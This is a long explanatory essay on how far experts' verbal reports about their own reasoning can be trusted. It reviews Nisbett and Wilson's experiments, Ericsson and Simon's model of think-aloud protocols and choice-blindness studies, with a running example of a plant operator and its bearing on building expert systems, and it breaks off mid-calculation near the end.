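# How reliable are experts' verbal reports about their own reasoning?

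## What does it mean for an expert's report to be reliable?

A verbal report is anything a person says about their own thinking, during a task or after it. Psychologists collect verbal reports as evidence of how people solve problems and reach judgments. In the 1980s, computer scientists collected them from specialists to build programs that could give the same kind of advice. People have long disputed how far to trust verbal reports, and the modern dispute begins with Nisbett and Wilson (1977). In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, they argued that people have little or no direct access to the thinking behind their judgments and mostly offer a plausible guess. Ericsson and Simon (1980) answered in *Verbal Reports as Data* that some kinds of report are good evidence, and tried to specify which.

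### The operator and the valve

Suppose an operator in a chemical plant is watching a tank fill, and he shuts the feed valve when the gauge reads 70 percent. When a visitor asks why, he says, "If the level goes over 80, you shut the feed." The rule is sensible and probably comes from the plant's manual, and he may well follow it on most days. But it doesn't cover shutting the valve at 70 percent, and he doesn't seem to notice.

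The operator may have acted because the level was climbing faster than usual or the pump sounded wrong. His judgment that the feed had to stop is the product of his thinking, and he can report it easily. The process is whatever led him from gauges and noises to that judgment. Nisbett and Wilson's case rests on this distinction, which they illustrate with an example from the psychologist George Miller. People asked for their mother's maiden name recall it at once, but when asked how they came up with it, they can usually say only that it just came to them.

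The line between product and process is blurred because people pass through intermediate products on the way to a final one, and they may report these correctly without knowing how they got from one to the next. Nisbett and Wilson describe an acquaintance who claimed to know exactly how he had retrieved the name: he first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. They count this as a confusion, since it leaves open how he retrieved the uncle's surname. They are surely right as far as a theory of memory is concerned, but the intermediate step is still useful to someone who wants to rebuild the man's procedure. Similarly, if the operator had told his visitor that the level had jumped four points since he last looked, he would have been reporting an intermediate product, and she would have learned more from it than from his rule.

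### Why builders needed experts to talk

An expert system is a program that gives advice in a narrow field by applying knowledge from specialists. A knowledge engineer gets this knowledge and writes it into the program, usually as if-then rules. Each rule pairs a condition with a conclusion or an action, such as "if the level is above 80 percent, then shut the feed." The program checks which conditions hold, draws the conclusions, and checks again, since one rule's conclusion may satisfy another's condition. Knowledge elicitation refers to the methods for getting the knowledge, such as interviewing specialists or asking them to think aloud over sample cases.

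In the 1980s, the builder of an expert system typically wrote its rules by hand and had to rely largely on the expert for them. Manuals and textbooks covered the principles and the standard cases, but a specialist was worth copying for the shortcuts and exceptions, which often nobody had written down. A knowledge engineer from outside the field couldn't easily spot a bad rule by reading it, so the program followed the rules as the expert stated them. A program with only the operator's rule would leave the valve open at 70 percent.

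People who design psychological tests use "reliable" to mean consistent: the same person gives the same answer twice. The operator would probably recite the 80 percent rule every time, so his report would be reliable in this sense. But a knowledge engineer needs to know whether she can rely on it as an account of how he decides.

### What the visitor asked for

The visitor asked the operator about his thinking afterwards, so she got a retrospective report. If she had asked him to talk while he worked, she could have made a think-aloud protocol, which is a transcript of a person voicing their thoughts during a task without explaining them. During the task, he can voice his thoughts as they occur (Ericsson and Simon built a model of short-term memory around this point). Afterwards he has to recall them, and by the end of the shift he may remember little of a ten-second decision.

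She also asked about one valve on one day, and he answered with a general rule. Ericsson and Simon list several ways a person might arrive at a general description of what he does. He may know his procedure and recite it. He may remember an episode or two and generalise, or run through a task again in his head and infer the procedure from that. Or he may draw on what he knows about how the task *ought* to be done. All of these can produce the same sentence, and Ericsson and Simon see no reason to expect the speaker to know how limited his answer is. This is a problem for expert systems, because an if-then rule is a general statement. A knowledge engineer who asks directly for rules is asking for the kind of report that leaves the most room for theorising. She might do better to collect accounts of particular cases and generalise from them herself.

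Asking "why" adds another difficulty. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy* (Hurlburt, 1990) describes a method in which people hear a beep and report whatever was in their experience at that moment. Hurlburt never asks them to explain the experience or say whether it is typical, because he thinks they would have to infer the answer.

Veridicality is the degree to which a report matches the thinking it describes, with nothing left out and nothing invented. If the expert leaves something out, the program will lack a rule it needs, and this becomes apparent when a case requires that rule. An invention adds a rule that nobody follows, which may work quite well until a case comes up where it is wrong. The operator's report seems to have both faults, since he left out whatever made him act and gave a threshold that the tank had not reached.

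Verbal reports unavoidably leave something out. Hurlburt's subjects took as long as thirty minutes to describe one second of experience, which suggests that anyone talking at normal speed omits a great deal. His evidence is itself verbal reports, so a sceptic need not accept it. But Ericsson and Simon, who trust thinking aloud far more than he does, also expect reports to be too short. They knew of no study using general instructions in which the investigator complained that people reported too much from their actual memories.

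Reactivity is a change in a person's thinking caused by having to report it. It can make even an accurate report misleading, because the report describes how the person thinks when asked to talk. In one experiment that Ericsson and Simon discuss, people solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Those who had to state a reason for each move found shorter solutions and then did better on a harder version. This effect is useful for teaching, but it means the reports don't show how the same people would have solved the puzzle in silence.

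### The demand for outside confirmation

Psychologists had already tried to solve these problems by training the observer. Early in the twentieth century E. B. Titchener took laboratory introspection well beyond the limits set by his teacher Wilhelm Wundt, and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Mental Imagery*, he believed that suitable training would avoid the pitfalls. But training did not produce agreement. In the standard story, which *Imageless Thought* (2006) retells, one school held that every thought reduces to sensory images, another found subjects who could not analyse all their thoughts that way, and more introspection could not settle the matter. Titchener himself complained in *The Schema of Introspection* (1912) that the word "introspection" was highly equivocal. In *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it* (1913), Watson objected that psychologists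 blamed the observer's training when a result failed to repeat, whereas a physicist would have blamed the apparatus. His behaviourism dropped consciousness from the science and studied only behaviour. *Introspection and the Würzburg School* disputes that flawed method explains the decline of introspection, and gives some weight to biography and historical accident. Lashley was also a behaviourist, but in *The Behavioristic Interpretation of Consciousness* (1923) he kept a place for introspection as a "preliminary survey", provided that "the chain and transit of objective measurement", the land surveyor's tools, came after it. Ericsson and Simon think that because psychologists valued reports only as a source of ideas, hardly anyone worked out how to collect them properly, and psychologists condemned think-aloud protocols along with everything else called introspection.

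### Four checks

Investigators cannot observe an expert's thinking directly, so they can only compare the report with behaviour or with what other people say. There are four main ways to do this.

A researcher can manipulate a cause and see whether people name it. Suppose she tests 200 operators on a simulator with the level at 70 percent. The level climbs slowly for half of them, chosen at random, and fast for the other half. If 20 of the slow group and 60 of the fast group shut the valve, the random assignment gives her good grounds for attributing the difference to the rate of climb. She then asks the 60 why they shut it. If hardly any mention the rate, their reports as a group omit something that affected their decisions.

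Going by the slow runs, about 20 of the 60 would have shut the valve anyway, so roughly 40 shut it because of the rate and should have mentioned it (assuming that a fast climb never makes anyone less inclined to shut it). We can't tell from the experiment which 40, so an individual operator who leaves out the rate may be right about himself. Nisbett and Wilson concede that the factor they manipulated in their own experiments may often have been necessary for the response without being sufficient, so people who named something else may have named a more important cause. They also allow that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. And an investigator can only test the causes she thinks of varying, so she won't discover that the pump's noise matters if the simulator is silent.

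Even if most of the operators name the rate, they may have guessed. One test is to describe the scene to someone who wasn't there, ask her what would lead an operator to shut the valve, and compare her answer with the operators' reports. Nisbett and Wilson count a report as evidence that the speaker was aware of the influence only if it is more accurate than the observer's guess. In their 1977 work, the speakers' reports were mostly no more accurate. Equal accuracy doesn't show that an operator guessed, because he may have remembered what the observer guessed. Shared mistakes are better evidence that he did, since people drawing on different information should make different mistakes. Greater accuracy doesn't prove that the operator can observe his own reasoning, because he knows where he was looking and what he was trying to do, and this can give him an advantage even if he has no view of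 the process. The observer should be another operator, since an outsider would do worse simply from not knowing the trade.

A knowledge engineer may not care about the result of this second check. Nisbett and Wilson expect car mechanics to be reasonably accurate about how they weigh the signs of ignition trouble against those of carburettor trouble, because the trade has clear rules that mechanics can describe. Nisbett and Wilson deny that this accuracy comes from introspection. But a rule that a mechanic recites from his training is as useful to an expert system as one he noticed himself using, provided he does use it.

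To find out whether he does, she can set explanations aside and fit a model to his decisions. Give the valve operator sixty simulated cases and have him rate from 0 to 100 how urgent it is to shut the feed. Put the readings on a common scale, and then find the numbers *a*, *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃ that bring this formula closest to his ratings:

urgency = *a* + *b*₁ × level + *b*₂ × rate of climb + *b*₃ × pressure

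This is ordinary regression, which is called policy capturing when applied to a person's judgments. Each *b* estimates how much a reading affected his ratings. If he says that pressure counts most, but *b*₃ is near zero even though pressure varied widely and independently of the other readings, he has probably misdescribed those sixty judgments.

The formula may also fail to show how he decides. If rate and pressure always had equal values in the sixty cases, then 3 × rate + 1 × pressure and 1 × rate + 3 × pressure would give identical predictions, and fitting could not distinguish them. He might also be following a conditional rule, such as ignoring the rate below 60 percent and treating a fast climb as an emergency above that. The formula would represent this rule as weights on level and rate, and could predict his judgments fairly well without resembling his reasoning. Even if his stated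 weights match the fitted ones, he may have guessed them. Nisbett and Wilson therefore want investigators to ask for the weights before the person has seen the cases, or to ask what weights the average colleague uses, and to credit the person's report only with accuracy beyond that of those answers.

Finally, the engineer can run the stated rules as a program. Ericsson and Simon describe the ideal in psychology as a model explicit enough to produce the behaviour from the information the person had, and an expert system is a crude attempt at one. She enters the rules as the expert gave them and tries them on old cases. The operator's rule fails at once, because at 70 percent the program leaves the valve open and he shut it. A friendly listener might have filled that gap without noticing, but the program can't, so this is a good check for omissions. However, she can't tell from a failure alone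 whether a rule is missing, a threshold is wrong, or the program lacks information the operator had, such as the sound of the pump.

Agreement is harder to interpret, because different methods can produce the same answer. Ericsson and Simon use the example of multiplying 17 by 45 in one's head. One person might work out 45 × 7 = 315 on the way to 765, while another might take 17 × 90 = 1,530 and halve it. A pocket calculator also gives 765. The intermediate numbers distinguish these methods, so a program that also reproduces the steps in a think-aloud protocol has passed a much harder test than one that only gets the answers right.

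Experts also revise their rules when they see them fail. When the operator sees the failure at 70 percent, he will probably add a rule, perhaps that you also shut the feed if the level is climbing by more than two points a minute. With that rule added, the program agrees with him on every case in the file. He may have used the rule all along, or it may be a guess that he made up to fit the one awkward case, when in fact he had heard the pump. If the pump was noisy every time the level climbed fast, the engineer can't tell from the old cases which it was. He will find out when the pump starts to fail while the level is rising slowly.

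## Why did Nisbett and Wilson doubt that people can observe their own reasoning?

Nisbett and Wilson would have expected the operator to come up with a rule about how fast the tank level was rising, and to believe it. On their account, he works out what would plausibly lead anyone to shut a valve, and a fast-rising level is an excellent reason. He would have given the same answer just as sincerely if he had actually reacted to the pump.

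George Miller, Ulric Neisser and other cognitive psychologists had already argued that people are conscious only of the products of their thinking. Nisbett and Wilson were sympathetic but saw three gaps in the argument. The earlier psychologists had relied on research into perception and memory, and cited no data on judgment or problem solving. They hadn't explained why people answer so fluently when asked why they like a friend or took a job. They also hadn't considered that these answers might sometimes be right.

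Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't report accurately how a particular stimulus affected their judgment. Sometimes people don't know that the stimulus was there, that their opinion has changed, or that they have done any thinking at all. When they explain themselves, they may be applying a causal theory they already held, often one they share with everyone around them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that when such explanations are right, it is because the theory happens to fit the case.

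Suppose a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that he asked himself why people enjoy parties, then quickly checked that the people he most dislikes weren't there. His answer is probably true, but a stranger could have given the same one.

### Pills, cords and a school bus

Much of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence came from experiments that social psychologists had run for other reasons. In one, by Nisbett and Schachter (1966), people took increasingly strong electric shocks. Some first took a dummy pill that they were told would cause palpitations, trembling and butterflies in the stomach, which are the symptoms a shock causes. The experimenters expected them to blame the pill for these symptoms and so tolerate stronger shocks. They did accept four times as much current as the people who could blame only the shock. Yet when the experimenters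 interviewed twelve of the pill-takers, only three said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. A typical subject said he had built radios as a boy and had maybe got used to shocks. When told the theory, subjects tended to find it interesting and think it probably applied to many people, but not to them.

The subjects may have been right and the theory wrong. Nisbett and Wilson reply that something about the pill must still have made the difference between the groups, and the subjects left the pill out of their explanations. This seems fair. But Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, pointed out that the argument was convenient for attribution theory, which explains behaviour by the causes people assign to their own feelings. Its supporters kept finding the behaviour they had predicted, but not the self-reports. If people can't report such things,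 the missing reports don't count against the theory.

Goethals and Reckman (1973) asked high school students for their opinions on 30 issues, including the busing of children to integrate schools. A week or two later they put students who agreed about busing into groups of three, with a fourth student who was secretly working for the experimenters and argued the other side. Most of the students who had favoured busing came to oppose it. The experimenters then asked everyone to recall their original opinion, and warned them that it would be checked against the first questionnaire. On average, the students who had favoured busing recalled having opposed it, and nobody said the discussion had changed their mind. Because these students didn't know their opinions had changed, they couldn't have explained how it happened.

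The best-known of the older experiments is Maier's (1931). He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together in as many ways as they could. The hard solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When someone had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord moving, and the person typically had the answer within 45 seconds. When asked how they got the idea, people said that it just dawned on them, or that it was the only thing left. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord.

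That third may have inferred the hint's influence rather than observed it. Maier had also found that twirling a weight on a cord helped no one, and he showed some people this useless hint before the real one. All of them said that the useless hint had helped and that the swaying cord had not. A weight on a cord looks more like the solution than a swaying cord does, so they seem to have picked the hint that looked more relevant. The people who credited the real hint may have done the same, with only one hint to pick from. Nisbett and Wilson admit that this is a single spatial problem, and that spatial thinking may be unusually hard to put into words. Ericsson and Simon later argued that people never attended to the information needed to answer questions of this sort, so they have to infer an answer.

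### Tide and nylon stockings

Nisbett and Wilson wanted their own experiments to involve everyday judgments, little deception, and people who plainly knew about both the stimulus and their own response. In one, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs, some chosen to bring a certain word to mind later. A student who had learned "ocean-moon" should be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the eight such cues raised the frequency of the target answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for their answer. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

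When the experimenters asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said that the pairs had probably had an effect. To compare these reports with the pairs' actual effect, Nisbett and Wilson calculated an "awareness ratio" for each target word, the number of people who reported an influence divided by the number who were influenced. They estimated the second number by subtraction, as in the operators' case. Suppose 100 students learn "ocean-moon" and 20 of them say "Tide", while only 10 say it in another 100 who never saw the pair. Then about 10 students said "Tide" because of the pair, and if 4 report its influence, the ratio is 4/10, or 40%. Suppose that for another word the count rises only from 10 to 13, and 6 people report an influence. Then the ratio is 6/3, or 200%, and at least some of the 6 must be wrong.

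The real ratios ran from 0 to 244%, but they should have stayed near 100% if the students had detected the influence. (Even a ratio of 100% wouldn't prove that they had, because the ten who reported an influence might include people who would have said "Tide" anyway.) But the ratio's denominator is small and uncertain. If half of the 81 students learned a given pair, a rise from 10% to 20% amounts to about four people, and chance could easily have made it one or seven. So students with fairly good insight might also have produced some ratios far from 100%. Nisbett and Wilson got better evidence when they described the study to outsiders and asked which cues would work. The outsiders' guesses were positively correlated with the students' reports, and both were slightly negatively correlated with the true effects.

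The most famous case is a study of stockings. The researchers, pretending to run a consumer survey, asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but explained their choice by features like the knit or the weave. Nobody mentioned position, and when the interviewer asked about it, virtually everyone denied that it mattered, usually with a worried glance that suggested they found the question bizarre. A survey of 378 people about nightgowns also showed a preference for the right.

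In another study, 60 students estimated how the average student had behaved in three experiments. Some had first learned how one student behaved, and this anchor strongly influenced their estimates in some of the experiments and not at all in others. These students reported the same moderate reliance on it each time. In a fourth study, students watched one of two interviews with the same teacher, who acted warm in one and cold in the other. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were the same in both, but most of those who saw the cold version found all three irritating. They denied that disliking him had affected these ratings, and said that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them dislike him.

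People also reported influences that Nisbett and Wilson couldn't detect. In one study, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no measurable difference to the emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. In another study, people rated a documentary film. Of those who heard a power saw during the film, 55% said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings, but it had not lowered the average. Showing the film out of focus also had no effect, but in that case most people correctly said so.

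Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, thought that the subjects were responding to demand characteristics, which are cues about the answer the experimenter wants. This is plausible for the film study, where the experimenter apologised for the poor viewing conditions and then asked whether they had affected the ratings. It is less convincing for the stocking study, because asking shoppers whether position mattered also hinted that it did, and they still said no.

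### The choice of situations

Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about them. This is a serious limitation, since a collection of such cases can't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life. They add that they chose badly, since most of the stimuli they expected to influence people did not, and many they expected to have no influence did. They found the position effect by accident, while trying and failing to influence shoppers with the smell of the clothes. In general, they predicted the effects no more accurately than their subjects reported them.

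That makes it hard to accuse them of rigging the results. It also fits their theory, because a psychologist guessing in advance and a subject explaining afterwards would draw on much the same ideas. But Nisbett and Wilson tested minor and peculiar influences, and few people have a theory about how an item's position on a table affects their choice. If they had varied the price of the stockings, most shoppers would probably have noticed and said so. Nisbett and Wilson could accept this, because they expect people to be right when the real cause is prominent and plausible and has few tempting alternatives.

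Nisbett and Bellows ran an experiment to test this expectation. Women read the file of an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five facts: whether the file described her as attractive, whether she had superb academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged how likable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, and said how each fact had affected each judgment. Observers who had seen no file said how such facts would affect them. Nisbett and Wilson give these correlations:

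| Judgment | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

It is common knowledge that credentials should affect a judgment of intelligence and spilled coffee should not. The readers accurately reported what had influenced their judgments of intelligence, and the observers' guesses correlated .98 with the actual effects. Both groups had little or no accuracy about the other judgments. Nisbett and Wilson infer that both were relying on the same theories about what influences such judgments.

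The figures don't quite support so strong a conclusion. Each correlation is calculated from only five pairs of averages, one for each fact, so a value of .14 is compatible with anything from a strong negative relation to a strong positive one. Averaging can also hide what individuals know about themselves. Suppose the applicant's looks make Ann like her more and Beth like her less by the same amount, and both women say so. Their average report is zero, and so is the average effect. An observer who guesses that looks make no difference is then exactly as accurate as the women's average report, though each woman knew something about herself that he didn't.

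Smith and Miller objected to the statistical tests in several of these studies. They reanalysed the Nisbett and Bellows data and found clear evidence that the readers did have access to their own mental processes. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, cite three later studies by other researchers in which people predicted their own responses better than observers did. The claim that people do no better than observers was therefore too strong. But Beauvois and Cambon (1997), in *On-line vs. Memory-based orientations and self-report validity*, repeated part of the Nisbett and Bellows study and again found no access among readers who were forming an impression of the applicant as they read. The result did not hold for readers who had set out to memorise the file, perhaps because they had to reach their judgment afterwards from facts they could recall, and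 so knew better which facts they had used.

### What counts as a process?

Even when people explain their own behavior better than observers do, Nisbett and Wilson can attribute this to private knowledge. For example, a man may know from experience that he hates being slapped on the back by strangers. They classify such knowledge as access to the content of his mind, not to its processes.

Smith and Miller complained that the position could not be falsified and that it did not define the processes people supposedly can't report. Their complaint is understandable, because it is hard to think of anything a person could say that Nisbett and Wilson would count as a report of a process. They say a person was guessing if his report is no more accurate than an observer's, and they can attribute any greater accuracy to his access to content rather than process. Maier's most inventive subject, a psychology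 professor, said he had pictured monkeys swinging from trees. Nisbett and Wilson allow that this image may have come before the solution and even helped with it, but they count it as an intermediate result.

Peter White published a refutation in 1980 and reviewed the dispute in 1988, for its tenth anniversary. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) quotes a 1987 passage in which he calls the original proposal untestable at present, because nobody can establish how much "introspective access" contributes to a report, or assume that more access would make the report more accurate. The only question left was whether knowing one's own thoughts makes one's explanations more accurate, and he found the tests of this inconclusive.

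Nisbett and Wilson's sweeping claim about mental processes survived largely because nobody could test it. Tests of their claim about the accuracy of people's reports gave mixed results. Only the claim about accuracy matters to a knowledge engineer.

Smith and Miller also objected to how Nisbett and Wilson used the word "cause". Researchers identify a cause by comparing groups that saw different things, but each subject sees only one version and so can't make that comparison. This is a good reason not to call the subjects foolish, but it doesn't make their explanations more accurate. Most people who explain a judgment can't make such a comparison either.

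Newell and Shanks develop another of Smith and Miller's arguments, about the stockings. Suppose a shopper examines the four pairs from left to right and prefers each new pair to the previous one unless it is worse. No pair is worse than the one before it, so she ends up choosing the rightmost pair without ever considering position. She was comparing quality, so on this view she was correct to say that she chose by quality and to deny that position had influenced her. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who sees flats on four successive days and takes the one seen on Thursday. Nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice. To show that the shopper was wrong about her reasoning, researchers would have had to ask whether she had compared the pairs in sequence, and nobody did.

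Nisbett and Wilson themselves suggested that the shoppers were "shopping around" and holding off from the garments they saw first, so the two sides mostly agree on what probably happened. They disagree about whether "quality" is a true answer. It may well describe what the shopper was thinking about, but it leaves out the part of her rule that determined her choice, which was to pick the later pair in a tie. Looking for the best quality would not be enough to choose between four identical pairs.

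*Telling Just What We Know (2025)* defends the shoppers on philosophical grounds. It argues that the sceptics tested whether people knew the psychological causes of their decision process, whereas introspection is of the process itself. It also argues that they confused introspection with reasoning and with looking back after the event. This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses the stocking experiment to show that introspection is worthless. But it does much less to defend the explanations people actually give, which are usually about causes and given after the event.

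Newell and Shanks review this and several other lines of research and conclude that there is little convincing evidence for unconscious influences on decisions. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept that the quality of much of the evidence depends on the questions subjects were asked, but think the review understates the evidence. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) agree that nobody has established an *intelligent* unconscious, but worry that readers will conclude there are no unconscious influences at all.

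### Choice blindness

None of the 1977 experiments can show that a particular person's explanation is wrong, only that a group's explanations are. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to test individuals. The experimenter showed each of 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and, on some trials, asked the person to explain the choice. In three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a hidden card to switch the photographs, so that the person picked up the face they had just rejected.

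In 354 such trials, people noticed the switch at once in only 46, or 13%. Including the switches they later claimed to have noticed, the figure was at most 26%. Even when the faces were quite different and people had unlimited time, they noticed no more than 27% of the switches at once. The experimenters described the trick as a hypothetical experiment to the people who had shown no sign of noticing it, and 84% of them said they would have spotted it.

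People who didn't notice the swap explained a choice they had not made. Some gave reasons that fitted only the substituted face, such as her dark hair when they had picked the blonde, so those reasons can't have been why they chose. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally picked, so their explanations still reflected something of the original choice. Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence between explanations from these trials and those from trials without a swap. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility, which they call a radical reading, that people normally make up their reasons and that any claim of truthful reporting needs to be argued for.

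I don't think the similarity shows that much. Most of what people say about an attractive face would suit many faces, and no rater could tell whether "nice eyes" was the reason for the choice or something the speaker had just noticed. In a study of 80 new participants, who detected 27.5% of the switches, Johansson and colleagues replaced the raters with word counts and a statistical method for comparing the meanings of texts. They still found very few differences between 228 explanations from trials without a switch and 163 from switched trials. This answers the suspicion that the raters had missed something, but the explanations could still be similar because people use stock phrases in both cases.

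People also fail to notice swaps when choosing things other than faces. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, had people choose between two jams or two teas, then swapped the contents of the containers before they sampled their choice again. People detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) also found the reverse error, in which people rejected a face they did want, with great confidence, when they had reached it through the wrong movement. People seem to sometimes judge what they chose by what they remember doing, which can also mislead them.

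### From shoppers to experts

The students and shoppers were making one-off judgments with little at stake, and often there was no right answer. An expert has judged hundreds of similar cases, has learned explicit rules for them, and has colleagues who will object if he breaks those rules. Nisbett and Wilson therefore expect experts to describe their reasoning more accurately, as with the car mechanics. They point to clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, who could describe at least roughly how they weighed the evidence. In the crisis-centre experiment, the judgment of intelligence is probably the closest to an expert's, because people share ideas about what should count as a sign of intelligence, and the readers reported very accurately what had influenced that judgment.

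The accuracy that experts' reports gain from training may not extend to the unwritten shortcuts and exceptions that make an expert worth copying. Nisbett and Wilson's list of easily missed influences is worrying here because it includes context, posture and tone of voice, small causes with large effects, and things that failed to happen. An experienced nurse might well become uneasy because a patient has *not* complained, but attribute her unease to his temperature.

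Experts have some protection against these errors. Nisbett and Wilson think that people overlook tone and posture partly because there are so few words for them, and a trade often has words that outsiders lack. A mechanic who can name a noise should find it easier to report than a driver would. But experience won't necessarily correct a wrong explanation. When the operator sees whether the tank overflowed, he learns whether he was right to shut the valve, but not whether he shut it because of the gauge or the pump. He could do the job well for twenty years and still be wrong about which one prompted him.

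The 1977 experiments also tested only answers given seconds or minutes after a judgment, usually to questions about its cause. Nisbett and Wilson concede that people might do better if they were interrupted during the process or told beforehand to pay attention to their thinking. They considered such procedures theoretically interesting but too far from ordinary life to mean much. These procedures are quite practical for a knowledge engineer, who can ask an expert to talk while working on a case.

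## When did Ericsson and Simon think verbal reports could be trusted?

Ericsson and Simon trusted people to report what they were attending to, provided that they reported it as they worked or very soon afterwards. They trusted reports much less when people had to give a reason, state a general rule or say what they would have done in other circumstances. They based this distinction on a model of how people produce verbal reports. They argued that psychologists who record what people say need such a theory, just as physicists who weigh things need at least a rudimentary theory of the pan balance.

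### From the gauge to the sentence

When the operator glances at the level gauge, the image stays briefly in a sensory store, and he recognises parts of it by matching them to patterns he already knows. Recognition may take only 50 to 100 milliseconds. Its intermediate steps leave nothing for him to report, so he can say that the gauge reads 70 percent but not how he recognised the reading.

The recognised pattern then enters short-term memory, which holds whatever he is attending to, or what Ericsson and Simon call heeded information. Short-term memory has room for only a few familiar patterns at once, perhaps four, so new thoughts soon push out old ones. Some of these come from long-term memory, which is large and lasting but slow to use. If the reading reminds him of a tank that overflowed last winter, that memory also has to enter short-term memory before he can mention it.

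An expert can voice a thought while it is in short-term memory. Part of the thought may also pass into long-term memory, where the expert can sometimes find it later, but Ericsson and Simon estimated that storing a new combination of familiar patterns takes eight to ten seconds. If the expert turns to something else before then without voicing the thought, it is probably lost.

An operator who is asked about his reasoning right after a task can report what remains in short-term memory and use it to recall the rest. If he is asked later, he has only long-term memory to search, and if he has filled the same tank twenty times, he may remember the wrong occasion.

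Ericsson and Simon deliberately kept the model simple so that psychologists with different theories of memory could accept it. It applies whether short-term memory is a separate store or the currently active part of long-term memory. They needed to assume only that people have direct access to what they have recently attended to and to nothing else about their thinking.

### Three levels of verbalization

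A request for a report should disturb someone's thinking more when it demands more extra work. Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of extra work.

At Level 1, the thought is already in words and the person only has to say them. For example, an experimenter might say, "Multiply 24 by 36 in your head, and say aloud whatever you say to yourself." Ericsson and Simon predict that talking will not change the person's thinking or slow it down.

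At Level 2, the person has to put something into words before reporting it, such as an image or a position on a board. This happens when someone is asked to think aloud while sliding numbered tiles into order. Putting thoughts into words takes time and some may go unspoken, but the person should still try the same moves in the same order as they would in silence.

At Level 3, the person has to select from his thoughts or produce new ones. Someone who is told "Report every traffic hazard you notice as you drive" must keep checking whether what he sees counts as a hazard. Choi and Arguello (2026) give the example of a moderator who asks, "Why did you do that?" A person who acted without thinking of a reason now has to find one, and may do the next step differently because he expects the same question again.

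On this account, a "why" question is harmless if the person already had the reason in mind. Ericsson and Simon use this to explain several experiments in which people who had to state the rule they were following performed no differently from people who didn't have to. They suggest that the people asked for a rule were probably forming rules anyway. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that there was little evidence of what people would have said in those tasks if they hadn't been asked for a rule. Until someone collects such evidence, the model can explain both a difference in performance and the lack of one.

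### Why reports leave things out

The operator may fail to mention the pump for any of three reasons. He may never have attended to the sound, because he recognised it as trouble and acted without any thought in between. He may have attended to it but not said so. Or he may have attended to it, said nothing, and forgotten it by the time the visitor asked.

People are most likely to go quiet when the work is hard, so a knowledge engineer may hear little about the thinking that most interests her. They also tend to leave out a thought that leads straight to an action, because the action takes over their attention. The psychologist Karl Duncker noticed this in people solving problems, and Adriaan de Groot noticed something similar in chess grandmasters considering their moves. Duncker concluded that a protocol is fairly reliable only for what it contains, so if the operator never mentions the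 pump, the engineer can't infer that the operator ignored it.

In one study that Ericsson and Simon discuss, people learned to sort items by whether they fitted a concept, and wrote down their rules. A week later they sorted the items again using their own written rules, and strangers sorted them using the same rules. The learners' second attempt agreed more closely with the strangers' sorting than with their own first attempt, so they had evidently known something the first time that they didn't write down. But agreement was high throughout, so they had left out little.

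If an interviewer presses someone to fill such a gap, the person may invent an answer. In another experiment, children played a wheel of fortune on which patterns signalled a win or a loss. One boy could predict the outcome but said he didn't know how the patterns differed. When the experimenters pressed him, he eventually described a difference that was wrong. Ericsson and Simon attribute the error to the information not being in his memory. His first answer, that he didn't know, was accurate, but an interviewer who wants a rule is likely to discard it.

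### Reports as data

Ericsson and Simon treated a verbal report as a piece of behaviour, like an eye movement or the time someone takes to answer. They thought the investigator's job was to build a model that would produce the report. Although they have a reputation for believing in verbal reports, they denied that a report has any privileged status as an observation of thinking, and they didn't ask anyone to take a speaker's word for it.

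Suppose the engineer asks the operator whether he was trying to bring the pressure down before he touched the feed, and he says yes. This is weak evidence, because he could easily say yes without consulting any memory of what he did. It would be stronger evidence if she asked whether he had been working towards anything in particular, and he named the pressure himself. The best evidence would be for him to mutter "get the pressure down first" while working, without being prompted. It is hard to explain why he would mention a specific and relevant goal at the right moment unless the goal was in his memory.

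Psychologists already relied on this kind of inference without noticing. When a participant states the solution to a problem, nobody doubts that he has solved it, since he could hardly have stated the solution otherwise. Ericsson and Simon wanted to apply the same reasoning to what people say while solving the problem.

They found only one study whose authors claimed that what people said *during* a task was inconsistent with what they did. Verplanck and Oskamp had people sort illustrated cards into two piles and state the rule they were using. When the experimenters rewarded correct sorting, people put 71.8% of the cards in the right pile but stated a correct rule on only 48.4% of trials, so they seemed to know more than they could say. But anyone can get half the cards right by guessing. If people knew the answer on a fraction *k* of trials and guessed on the rest, then

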